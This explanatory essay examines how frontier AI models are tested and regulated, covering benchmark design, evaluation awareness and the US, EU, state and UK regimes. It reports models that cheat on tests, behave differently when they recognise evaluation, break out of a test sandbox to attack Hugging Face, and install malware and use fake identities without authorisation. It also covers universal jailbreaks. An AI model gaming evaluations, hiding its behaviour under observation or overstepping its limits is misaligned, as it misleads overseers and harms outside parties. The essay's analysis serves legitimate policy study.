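ARC Prize also releases a new version of the test about once a year. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 3.0% on the new ARC-AGI-2 (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). Land's system reached 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 nine months later. Tests intended to challenge models for years now last only months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A regulator that renewed its test this often couldn't simply keep the old pass mark. A 50% pass mark, for instance, would have passed o3 on ARC-AGI-1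 and failed it on ARC-AGI-2.

### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

AILuminate is a safety test from MLCommons, an industry and academic association that develops AI benchmarks. It measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers in 12 published categories, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons also publishes the criteria for judging answers. The criteria allow financial advice, for example, if the chatbot warns the user that the advice may be unreliable.

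*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 English prompts, one for practice and one for official grades. MLCommons drew both at random from the same pool, with 1,000 prompts per category in each. Anyone can read 1,200 of the practice prompts, and developers can ask for the rest. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and has reserve prompts that it can rotate in. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four ways to take the test.

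| Test | Prompts | Who judges the answers | Can the developer publish the result under MLCommons' name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 public | Open-source software | No |
| Offline practice | Practice set | Open-source software | No |
| Online practice | Practice set | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
| Official | 12,000 confidential | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

The private evaluator is a group of AI models that together rate whether an answer breaks the criteria. MLCommons keeps the exact mix of models secret so that developers can't tune their own models to suit the evaluator. Developers can still see how it rates their models' answers in the online practice test.

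The grading formula is public:

relative score = model's share of unacceptable answers ÷ reference system's share

A relative score of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair", and 3 or more is "Poor". For example, if the reference system gives 240 unacceptable answers out of 12,000, a model that gives 100 has a relative score of about 0.42 and gets "Very Good". To get the top grade, "Excellent", a model may give at most 12 unacceptable answers out of 12,000, regardless of how many the reference system gives.

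MLCommons sets the reference score by taking the worse result of the two best small models with openly available weights, so the standard rises as these models improve. If the reference fell to 120 unacceptable answers, the same model with 100 would drop to "Good". Developers can therefore work out what would change their grade, even though they can't know what it will be.

The evaluator makes mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues designed it to avoid passing unacceptable answers, so it wrongly fails more acceptable ones. They also warn that a model's range of plausible scores can cover more than one grade. MLCommons has people check a small sample, but a developer that suspects a mistake in its official grade can't itself rerun the test.

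Each prompt is also a single message, and none imitates an expert attacker who adapts to the model's replies. Several frontier models received "Good" or "Very Good" grades, but all the models tested did worse on prompts designed to get around their safeguards, according to Stanford HAI.

AILuminate draws its practice and official prompts from the same pool, which *ARC-AGI-3* warns against. This is easier to defend for a safety test, because practice in handling harmful requests is part of what MLCommons wants to encourage. But MLCommons discourages tuning that raises a model's grade without making it correspondingly safer with real users, and it can exclude developers who do it.

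### When a model recognises a test

Even a new test item may not show how a model normally behaves, because the model may recognise it as a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's software similarly detected laboratory emissions tests, but a model can learn to tell tests from normal use during training, without anyone programming it to.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one example from a test and one from real use, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of a model using tools to carry out a task than on transcripts of chats.

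This experiment showed that models could recognise tests when researchers asked them to, but not how often they consider whether they are being tested when nobody asks. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. That figure counts only what the model wrote, so a lower figure for a later model could mean that it recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less.

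A model's test results can change if it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that models were less likely to act deceptively when they believed they were in a test. Developers have since replaced all the models used in these experiments, so the numbers may not apply to current ones. In June 2026, the testing nonprofit METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but didn't report how often this happened.

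Keeping test questions secret stops a model from memorising them, but a new question may still look like a test if its format is familiar or its setting is obviously artificial. Gemini's use of ARC's colour code showed that a model can recognise a format from very little information, though it didn't prove that the model knew it was in a test. Testers therefore need to make hidden tasks resemble ordinary work as well as keep them secret. Publishing a general requirement, such as a ban on helping attackers break into a network, reveals much less about the form of the test than publishing the tasks would.

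### One model, three scores

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows why a regulator should publish its scoring rules. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

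The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
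| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose, for example, that a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four properly, fails three and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so its time horizon is probably shorter than 20 hours. If the testers exclude the tasks it cheated on, it has solved four of seven, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. Under either of the last two rules, its time horizon appears to be longer than 20 hours.

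METR didn't consider any of its three results a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI that the model's software and research abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models.

If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of METR's rules but not under its standard one. The best rule also depends on the purpose of the test. Cheating should usually count as failure in a test of ordinary programming, but in a test of hacking ability, the testers may need to know that the model found an unexpected way into the system. A regulator could publish its rule for each test without revealing any of the tasks, as METR did when it explained its three results.

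Test conditions can also affect the results. METR thinks the wording of its instructions may have affected how often the model cheated. The software around a model can also change its score. Chollet and colleagues verified that a program from the developer Poetiq, which makes a model refine its answers repeatedly, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. If a regulator set a pass mark of 50% but didn't say whether it would allow such a program, Google wouldn't know whether its model would pass. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize may test a model both with basic software that works the same way for every company and with software that uses the developer's own features for managing long tasks. It reports the two results separately and labels each with the software used.

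## How clear are today's rules for testing frontier models?

The US government reviews frontier models under Executive Order 14409, which is public, and a framework that it refuses to publish. The European Union, California and New York publish much more of their rules. But those rules mostly require each developer to write and follow its own safety plan, so a developer can obey the law without its model passing any test common to all developers.

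### What the executive order requires

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Most of it deals with defending computer systems, but Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up two things for frontier models.

The first was a classified process for measuring how good a model is at advanced cyber work and setting the threshold at which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, consults other officials and then decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

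The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. A water company, for example, could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers have anything as good.

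The 30 days run until the trusted partners get the model. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March, its partners could have it on 31 March, but the order doesn't limit how long the public then waits. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq.

The order doesn't specify what the developer of a covered model must show to pass, or what officials should do if they find something alarming. Section 3 doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, so the order wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a covered model over the government's objections. The lawyers writing on Mondaq think participation may still be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds.

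The threshold is also based only on cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The FAA also writes and applies its own standards, but engineers outside the agency can read them and point out errors. Nobody without a clearance can check the NSA's threshold in this way.

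### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to those three companies and several others, including Meta and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the administration told them it would not publish the text.

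People in the industry worried that companies the White House hadn't briefed would stay out of the voluntary scheme because they knew too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Secrecy may therefore reduce participation, whereas a compulsory rule would apply even to companies that hadn't seen it.

In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right sent the White House a letter asking it to publish its AI framework, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, according to Stan.

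On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. It also asked for fast treatment, which the agencies had ten days to grant or refuse (Protect Democracy, 2026). It sued on 1 September. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers may use them, with no oversight from Congress. It also fears that officials could use secret criteria to reward or punish particular companies.

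The first release of documents ran to 132 pages, but the government had redacted almost everything. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn little from it except that the president's science adviser and the government's chief technology officer had been involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. It provided an index, which Bot Mutiny summarised in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

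| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged internal communications |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

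The first message about trusted partners is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving early access before they had finished writing the rules for it.

Much of the framework is probably procedure, which would be the easiest part to publish. Its seven pages leave little room for detailed cyber tests, and Axios reported that it was supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and protection against insiders who might steal a model.

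### The government's reasons

The White House has argued that some parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A spokesperson added that even if things are unclassified, that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

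The reasons for withholding the messages about trusted partners are fairly strong. The government says it drew up the lists of partners from confidential customer lists that AI companies had submitted, and competitors would like to see those customer lists. Attackers might also want to know which companies have a powerful hacking tool that nobody else can get. But these reasons apply to the partners' names, not to the criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does. A hospital could then find out whether it qualified without learning who else had.

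The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security and that it couldn't release any part separately. Disclosing some passages might do such damage, but it is hard to believe that disclosing the rules on, say, who owns the test results would. The spokesperson's remark also implied that at least some of the material was unclassified.

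The largest gap concerns the administration's position on legal authority. The only record it identified on the subject is the draft order from May, which it withheld as privileged. The government could state which laws it relies on without disclosing the candid legal advice that a president has good reason to keep private.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments by 6 November. Congress may get the text before the public does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both houses that month and that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. From January, those leaders will be able to demand documents that the government can withhold from an ordinary requester.

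### Restrictions without published criteria

The government restricted two companies' models in the summer of 2026 without publishing criteria for either decision. Anthropic's nineteen-day suspension shows that the government can restrict models without relying on the executive order. The Commerce Department used export controls, which are binding. Section 3 of the order didn't prevent this, because its language on licensing limits only what that section authorises, not older powers.

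The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department broad powers to require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with certain foreigners inside the United States. Officials can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, and the Act exempts them from the usual duty to consult the public. A company with customers and employees from many countries may find it hard to apply an export limit to some users and not others.

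An emergency can justify acting before a rule exists. The FAA also grounds aircraft at short notice, but it issues an airworthiness directive that describes the defect and what owners must do before the aircraft can fly again. Anthropic's customers had no equivalent document, and rivals that wanted to avoid the same treatment could not tell from the case which abilities or safeguards had mattered.

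The legal basis for limiting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to identify, and there may not have been one. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release, and a government doesn't need legal authority to make a request. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the White House had worked closely before the model's debut on 9 July. Google announced on 21 July that it had also let the government use its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Both cases came before the date on the finished framework, so neither company could have relied on it.

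These companies may have been glad to cooperate, but a company that knows the government can take a rival's models offline has a strong reason to agree even to a request it considers mistaken. Outsiders can't tell whether these companies agreed willingly or under pressure, because a private agreement leaves no decision for them to read or a court to review.

### Fewer public test results

The public used to learn something about government testing from reports by CAISI, the AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST. In September 2025, for example, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

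The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name follows a 29 September order in which Trump told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In April the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

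Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to please the industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen. Published reports would help outsiders judge whether the findings had changed.

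CAISSI's silence doesn't affect who decides whether a model is covered, since Executive Order 14409 gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a consulting role. The silence matters more for dangers the order leaves out, such as biological weapons, for which the public has no NSA designation to rely on either.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The public can read what they promised. Each company will

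- monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
- hire an outside auditor to check it independently;
- have an independent committee of its board review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies. It might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would first have to establish exactly what the company had promised.

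The AI accord describes who should check frontier models but not what result they should require. The companies that signed it met US officials on 3 December to agree on dates, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to hiring an auditor by the end of December and to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has to settle the standards for the audit.

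The accord is still more open than the framework. Outsiders can check in January whether each company has an auditor and whether its board committee has met, but they can't make similar checks on the government's reviews.

### The European Union

Developers can tell in advance whether the EU AI Act is likely to cover them. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is similarly capable.

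Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Duties this general are standards in the legal sense. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains one way to meet them. Companies that sign it must examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable and justify the decision.

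The code works much like an FAA advisory circular. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show the Commission that it meets the law in some other way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under the code, the regulator gets much more information than the public. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each model, normally before release. The signatory has to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The test items stay with the developer and any outside evaluators.

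Unlike an airliner, an AI model doesn't need approval before release in the EU. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to run its own evaluations, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has held these powers for only a few months, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will judge the level of risk a developer considers acceptable.

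### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths in one incident. They must follow the framework and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model.

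SB 53 handles secrets more carefully than the White House has. A developer can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. If the US government applied the same rules to its seven-page framework, the public would see the headings and the unclassified parts.

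California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let anyone block a release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That wording left as much to later judgement as "drive reasonably" does. The governor and legislature then removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law.

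New York will be stricter in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The Act also creates an office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested many frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily and the institute can't stop them from releasing a model. It doesn't publish a threshold for choosing which models to test or a standard they must meet. It tells developers about the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them.

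The institute is fairly open about its methods. It gives away Inspect, the software it built to run tests, and has published results for some models, including joint reports with its American counterpart on models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. It keeps many test items secret, especially those about weapons. Its first published results, in May 2024, did not name the five models it had tested.

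Both the British and American arrangements are voluntary and lack a public pass mark. This secrecy matters less to developers in Britain because the institute advises them and does not approve a list of trusted partners. If Parliament allowed the institute to block a model, developers would need to know much more about how the institute reaches its conclusions.

The table compares the regimes by the five layers and adds a row on who can stop a release.

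| Layer | US order and framework | EU | California and New York | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Classified cyber threshold | Public | Public | No published threshold |
| What the developer must show | Nothing in the order; framework withheld | General duties public; developers set their own risk limits | That it follows its own published framework | Nothing |
| Accepted methods | Classified or withheld | Code public; each developer's details mostly confidential | Chosen by the developer and described in public | Partly public |
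| Exact test items | Classified | Confidential | Confidential | Mostly confidential |
| Results and reasons | Shared with developers "as appropriate" | Full reports to the AI Office; some public summaries | Public summaries, with redactions | Some public reports |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody under the order, but export controls can restrict access | The Commission | Nobody under these laws | Nobody |

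### A developer's own plan is not a pass mark

Under SB 53, two developers can release equally dangerous models with different safeguards and both obey the law. Suppose each tests whether its models can break into ten practice networks. The first promises in its framework to add stronger safeguards if a model gets into three of them, and the second promises to do so at seven. If both then build a model that gets into five, the first has to add safeguards before release and the second doesn't.

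In this system, the state makes developers keep their promises but doesn't decide what they promise. Under the same rules, an aircraft manufacturer would choose its own acceptable rate of catastrophic failures, publish it and pay a fine if it exceeded it.

SB 53 can discourage developers from making strict promises, because the attorney general can enforce a precise limit much more easily than a promise to "take appropriate measures." A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't prohibit clauses like the one OpenAI added to its framework in April 2025, which allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

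Still, starting with published frameworks fits the move from principles to rules that Schuett and colleagues recommend. Nobody has shown that getting into three practice networks is a better limit than getting into seven. Published frameworks let regulators see which commitments work before they write a common rule.

The EU has gone part of the way toward clear rules. Developers that sign its code still set their own limits, but the AI Office can challenge those limits as too loose. California's attorney general can act mainly when a company breaks its promises, misleads the public or fails to publish. The AI Office could in principle require the second developer in the example to lower its limit from seven networks to three. But it would have to do this one company at a time, and because most of the correspondence is confidential, other developers might not learn what it had decided.

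Outsiders often can't compare developers' published frameworks because the developers use different tests. One company may count practice networks, while another asks whether its model gives a beginner "significant" help. A customer who reads both frameworks can see that each company has set a threshold, but can't tell which threshold is safer.

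## Where does the comparison with aviation, medicine and finance fail?

People who want AI models regulated like aircraft or drugs are arguing by analogy. Frontier models resemble those products, they say, so the same kind of regulation should work. The argument needs five premises:

1. A regulator can say what the product is.
2. Testers can measure its main risks before anyone buys it.
3. The regulator can see what the company is building and testing.
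4. The harm begins when the company sells the product.
5. Somebody can justify the pass mark.

Aircraft and drugs fit all five premises reasonably well, but banks don't, because examiners supervise the bank continuously instead of approving each loan before it is made. If a premise fails for AI, that may therefore rule out pre-market approval but not other kinds of published rules.

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist who also led the 2008 study of FDA deadlines, tested much of this argument against the way the FDA works. He defines approval regulation as a regulator's combined power to make a company test its product and to keep the product off the market because of the results. In a later version of the essay, *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) concluded that the conditions for such a regime might not exist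 yet but could develop. Neither paper takes a position on whether approval is the best policy even for drugs.

### What counts as the product?

Every patient takes the same molecule that the drug company tested, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of people. AI models change much more easily. A developer or customer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new data, or connect it to software that lets it use tools. Either change can make it more dangerous. Even if nobody alters the model, the risk depends on where people use it. The defence think tank RUSI (2026) points out that the same model can underpin many systems with different risks.

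Carpenter sees a danger in defining "new product" too broadly or too narrowly. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 working days a year for reviews. If it reviews ten original models, it can spend 100 days on each. If the law also counts 490 modified versions as new products, the regulator has only two days for each model, and reviewers will miss things. But if the law counts only the originals, a dangerous modified version will escape review.

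AI models are also updated often, so a report about the March version of a model may not describe the version people use in May. The FDA can approve planned changes to medical software in advance, but this helps only when the manufacturer can describe the change beforehand.

Drug regulators didn't start with a ready-made definition of their product either. Carpenter and Ezell note that the law partly created the FDA's product, through categories such as the "investigational new drug". An AI law could require a new review whenever a developer trains a new base model, or whenever an update raises the score on a published screening test by more than ten points. The regulator would have to measure the increase from the last version it reviewed. Otherwise a developer could gain 15 points without a review by releasing five updates of three points each.

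This would work better for the developer's own updates than for customers' changes. A regulator can't review every business that fine-tunes a model, but it could require the original developer to test how dangerous the model becomes when others fine-tune it.

### Can testers measure the risks?

Carpenter's objection on measurement goes deeper. Insurers can estimate the expected harm from hurricanes or drug side effects with a simple calculation:

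expected harm per year = expected number of incidents × average cost of an incident

Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they know roughly how often it happens and how badly it harms patients. Nobody knows either for the worst harms from AI. One expert might expect a $1 billion incident once a century, an average of $10 million a year, while another might expect a $1 trillion incident every ten years, an average of $100 billion a year. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, and no existing data can show which is closer to the truth.

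In that example, the experts at least agree on what might go wrong. Carpenter thinks the list of possible harms is incomplete, because a capable model could cause harm in ways nobody has imagined. He warns against assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and Ezell cite the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", in which experts, perhaps helped by AI models, write detailed stories about possible disasters. He adds that a horrifying story alone doesn't justify the strictest possible rule.

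#### What evaluators think of their own tests

Professional AI evaluators also doubt how much their tests show. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure that results are informative much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a system, and then to several systems working together. Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

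Testers can also miss rare behaviour, just as a drug trial can miss a rare side effect. If a model attacks an outside computer in one of every 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will probably not reveal it. Customers who give the model a million tasks a day would trigger about 100 attacks a day. This assumes that the tests resemble the customers' tasks, which Mallen doubts.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that letting models use more computing power during a test changed how capable they appeared and which tasks they could solve. It also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A drug trial can give patients the wrong dose, but its doctors don't usually have to worry that the drug will exploit flaws in the test.

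Evaluators also have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four, according to NPR. A voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies have all the bargaining power. Regulators could fix this part of the problem by publishing a minimum testing period, which would require no scientific advance.

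#### What has improved since 2024

Testers can now measure several things that they couldn't when Carpenter wrote in January 2024. In December 2025, AISI reported that non-experts who used AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as people who used only the internet. The internet users served as a control group, as in a drug trial, so the result is better evidence of the models' effect than a quiz on virology would be. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that in the institute's studies, novices who used a model could also succeed at difficult laboratory tasks.

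Testers can measure safeguards as well. AISI's experts took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold. The experts still found a way around the rules of every system they tested.

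These studies measure what a model can do for someone, or how long its safeguards hold against a skilled attacker. They don't predict how often people will attempt an attack, or what a model will do on its own in situations the testers didn't set up. The second premise is therefore much stronger for a rule about abilities than for a claim that a model is safe. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that test results are still among the best evidence there is. Mallen thinks some results are very meaningful, and that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

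#### Drug testing was once immature too

The FDA began regulating drugs before the science was finished, but without full approval power. As Carpenter and Ezell recount, a 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but not block them before sale. (Vaccines had something closer to approval from 1902.) In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and a year later Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962 it also required proof of effectiveness. In the meantime scientists had developed better clinical trials and statistics, and the FDA's demands gave companies a reason to use them.

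This history supports starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learning from them. But Congress acted after people had died. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a gradual approach may be too slow if society can't recover from the first really serious AI disaster. People who think such a disaster is likely have a reason to want strict rules early, even if those rules rely on poor tests.

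### Can the regulator see what developers do?

A company can't easily test a new drug on thousands of people in secret, because hospitals, ethics boards and patients all know about it. Insurers also discourage unapproved treatments, since they generally won't pay for them. But an AI developer can train a model in its own data centre, use it for months and tell nobody. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways a regulator could be misled. It might never learn that a model exists, see only some of the tests, or approve the original and miss a modified version.

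Bank regulators deal with secretive firms by sending in large numbers of examiners. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 of them in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. AI testers don't have that many staff, and in some countries they have no legal right to inspect companies' models. Britain's AISI can't compel companies to share theirs (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The following month, a British minister said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

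Governments could change most of this by law. The FDA sees drug trials partly because companies must register a drug with it before testing it on people. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power and electricity, so a government could require data-centre operators to report large training runs. This rule would work less well if small companies learned to build equally capable models with much less computing power.

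Even the FDA has incomplete information about the drugs it approves. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. Incomplete information is therefore a weak argument against having any approval system, though it does suggest that an AI regulator should get its evidence before release, while the company still needs approval.

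### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that can use tools and work through long tasks) could carry out cyberattacks. Agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

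The analogy fails most clearly because an AI model can cause harm before it is sold, when a rule that takes effect at the moment of sale doesn't yet apply. An unsuccessful drug usually sits on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, but thieves can steal an unreleased model and its developer can use it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse by staff, theft and harmful actions by the model itself as dangers that can arise before public release. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies may use their best models internally for long periods to speed up their own research, without any regulator seeing it.

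In October 2026, AISI similarly warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", and that several of the practices used to manage them had fallen behind. The institute had its own accident during a routine cyber test, when agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*, the agents tried to install malicious software and invented fake identities to persuade people to approve their actions, and researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

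A regulator that demands more testing could therefore cause more accidents unless it also sets rules for containing the tests, including the ones it runs itself.

#### Would laboratory rules fit better?

Aviation and medicine already have rules that apply before a product is sold. The FDA can block a drug trial before the first volunteer takes the drug. US rules restrict test flights to areas over water or thinly populated land. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous viruses must register with the US government and show that they can contain the viruses, even if they never sell anything.

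Laboratory rules are the closest match for the Hugging Face attack because they apply to the work itself. OpenAI has since moved in this direction voluntarily. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by outsiders, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. It trains frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. OpenAI currently decides for itself whether a model passes these reviews, but a regulator could turn them into published conditions.

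Unlike a laboratory, which knows which virus is in its freezer, a developer learns what a model can do only during or after training. One answer is to test repeatedly during training. A developer that tested at 10²⁵ operations and after each doubling of computing power up to 10²⁶ would run only four tests, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵. But the model could acquire a dangerous ability between two tests, so the containment would have to be strong enough for the next level as well.

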